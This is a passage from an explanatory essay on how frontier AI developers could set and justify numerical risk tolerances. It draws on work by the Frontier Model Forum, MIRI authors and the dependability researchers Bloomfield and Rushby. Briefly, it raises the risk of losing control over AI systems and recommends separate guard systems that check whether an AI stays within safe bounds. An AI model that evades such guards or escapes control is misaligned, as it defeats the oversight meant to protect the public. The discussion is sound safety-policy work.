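The main argument for a numerical tolerance is that developers otherwise set one implicitly, through their choice of safeguards. As Stelling and colleagues argue, outsiders struggle to scrutinise an implicit tolerance or to notice when a company lowers its standards. A tolerance stated only in words is also hard to scrutinise, because "significantly more likely" could mean 10% more likely to one reader and ten times as likely to another.

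Some doubt that anyone knows enough to produce meaningful figures. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often use records of component failures, while numerical estimates for AI usually come from expert opinion. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. The risk of losing control over an AI system is particularly hard to estimate because there are no relevant historical data.

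Collman and his co-authors share the doubts about present knowledge but draw a different conclusion. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about AI, and consider extinction-level disasters from frontier research very likely. They reviewed five frameworks, most from early 2025, and found that developers mainly list the dangers they can foresee and test for those. In their view, this implies unjustified confidence that unlisted dangers are small.

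Collman and colleagues want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that a test misses a dangerous capability. They also want developers to state how much remaining risk they accept and to explain every figure. Even a rough estimate would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance. Collman and colleagues predict that honest figures would show continued development to be reckless, but companies haven't published such figures.

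They suggest a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways nobody has anticipated as an example of a useful guess. Spread evenly over 50 years, that risk would be about 0.001 a year, a thousand times the tolerance of one in a million. A LOPA table would leave this risk out, and a perfect classifier for known kinds of misuse would hardly change the total.

Separating the limit from the estimate resolves part of the disagreement. Society can decide, without any failure data, to tolerate one catastrophe in a million years. Whether a particular model meets that limit is a factual question, and the answer may be unknown. If a developer estimates the risk at between one in ten million and one in a thousand per year, it has not shown that the model meets the limit. A regulator could then refuse permission or openly accept the uncertainty. Publishing the whole range would also guard against false precision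 better than publishing a single figure.

### Advice from dependability researchers

In a paper for a 2024 conference organised by Britain's AI safety institute, Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to begin with a broader analysis of what could go wrong. Both have long worked on assurance for critical systems, such as the software that controls aircraft. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to requirements that did not deal with every hazard, rather than to software that failed to meet its requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the design did not deal with a single faulty sensor. A limit of one failure in a billion hours gives no protection against a hazard that the analysis has missed or underestimated.

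Bloomfield and Rushby suggest borrowing the idea of a design basis, the worst events that a system must withstand. For a nuclear plant, this might include the largest credible tsunami. An AI developer could similarly specify the most capable group of attackers its safeguards must resist. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a complete list of such events may be hard to draw up for AI. They also want developers to look beyond the worst cases, because small harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them at vast scale.

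For protection, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are separate, relatively simple systems that check whether the main system stays within safe bounds. A nuclear plant's guard can rely on a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, without a detailed picture of the reactor core. They compare relying on adjustments to the AI model itself to having a fox guard a henhouse. They also recommend that developers plan how a system can fail safely and how people would recover from an accident. Such plans are less useful against harms that can't be undone.

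Finally, they want a safety argument to state both how safe the system is and how confident its developers are in that figure. The second number can matter more than the first. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its safeguards have a PFD of 0.00001, but the PFD is 0.01 if the developer is wrong. The average is

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 50 times the permitted PFD. For the model that would lead to an attack once in ten years without safeguards, this means one attack in about 20,000 years instead of one in a million. To bring the average down to even twice the permitted PFD, the developer would have to be 99.9% confident.
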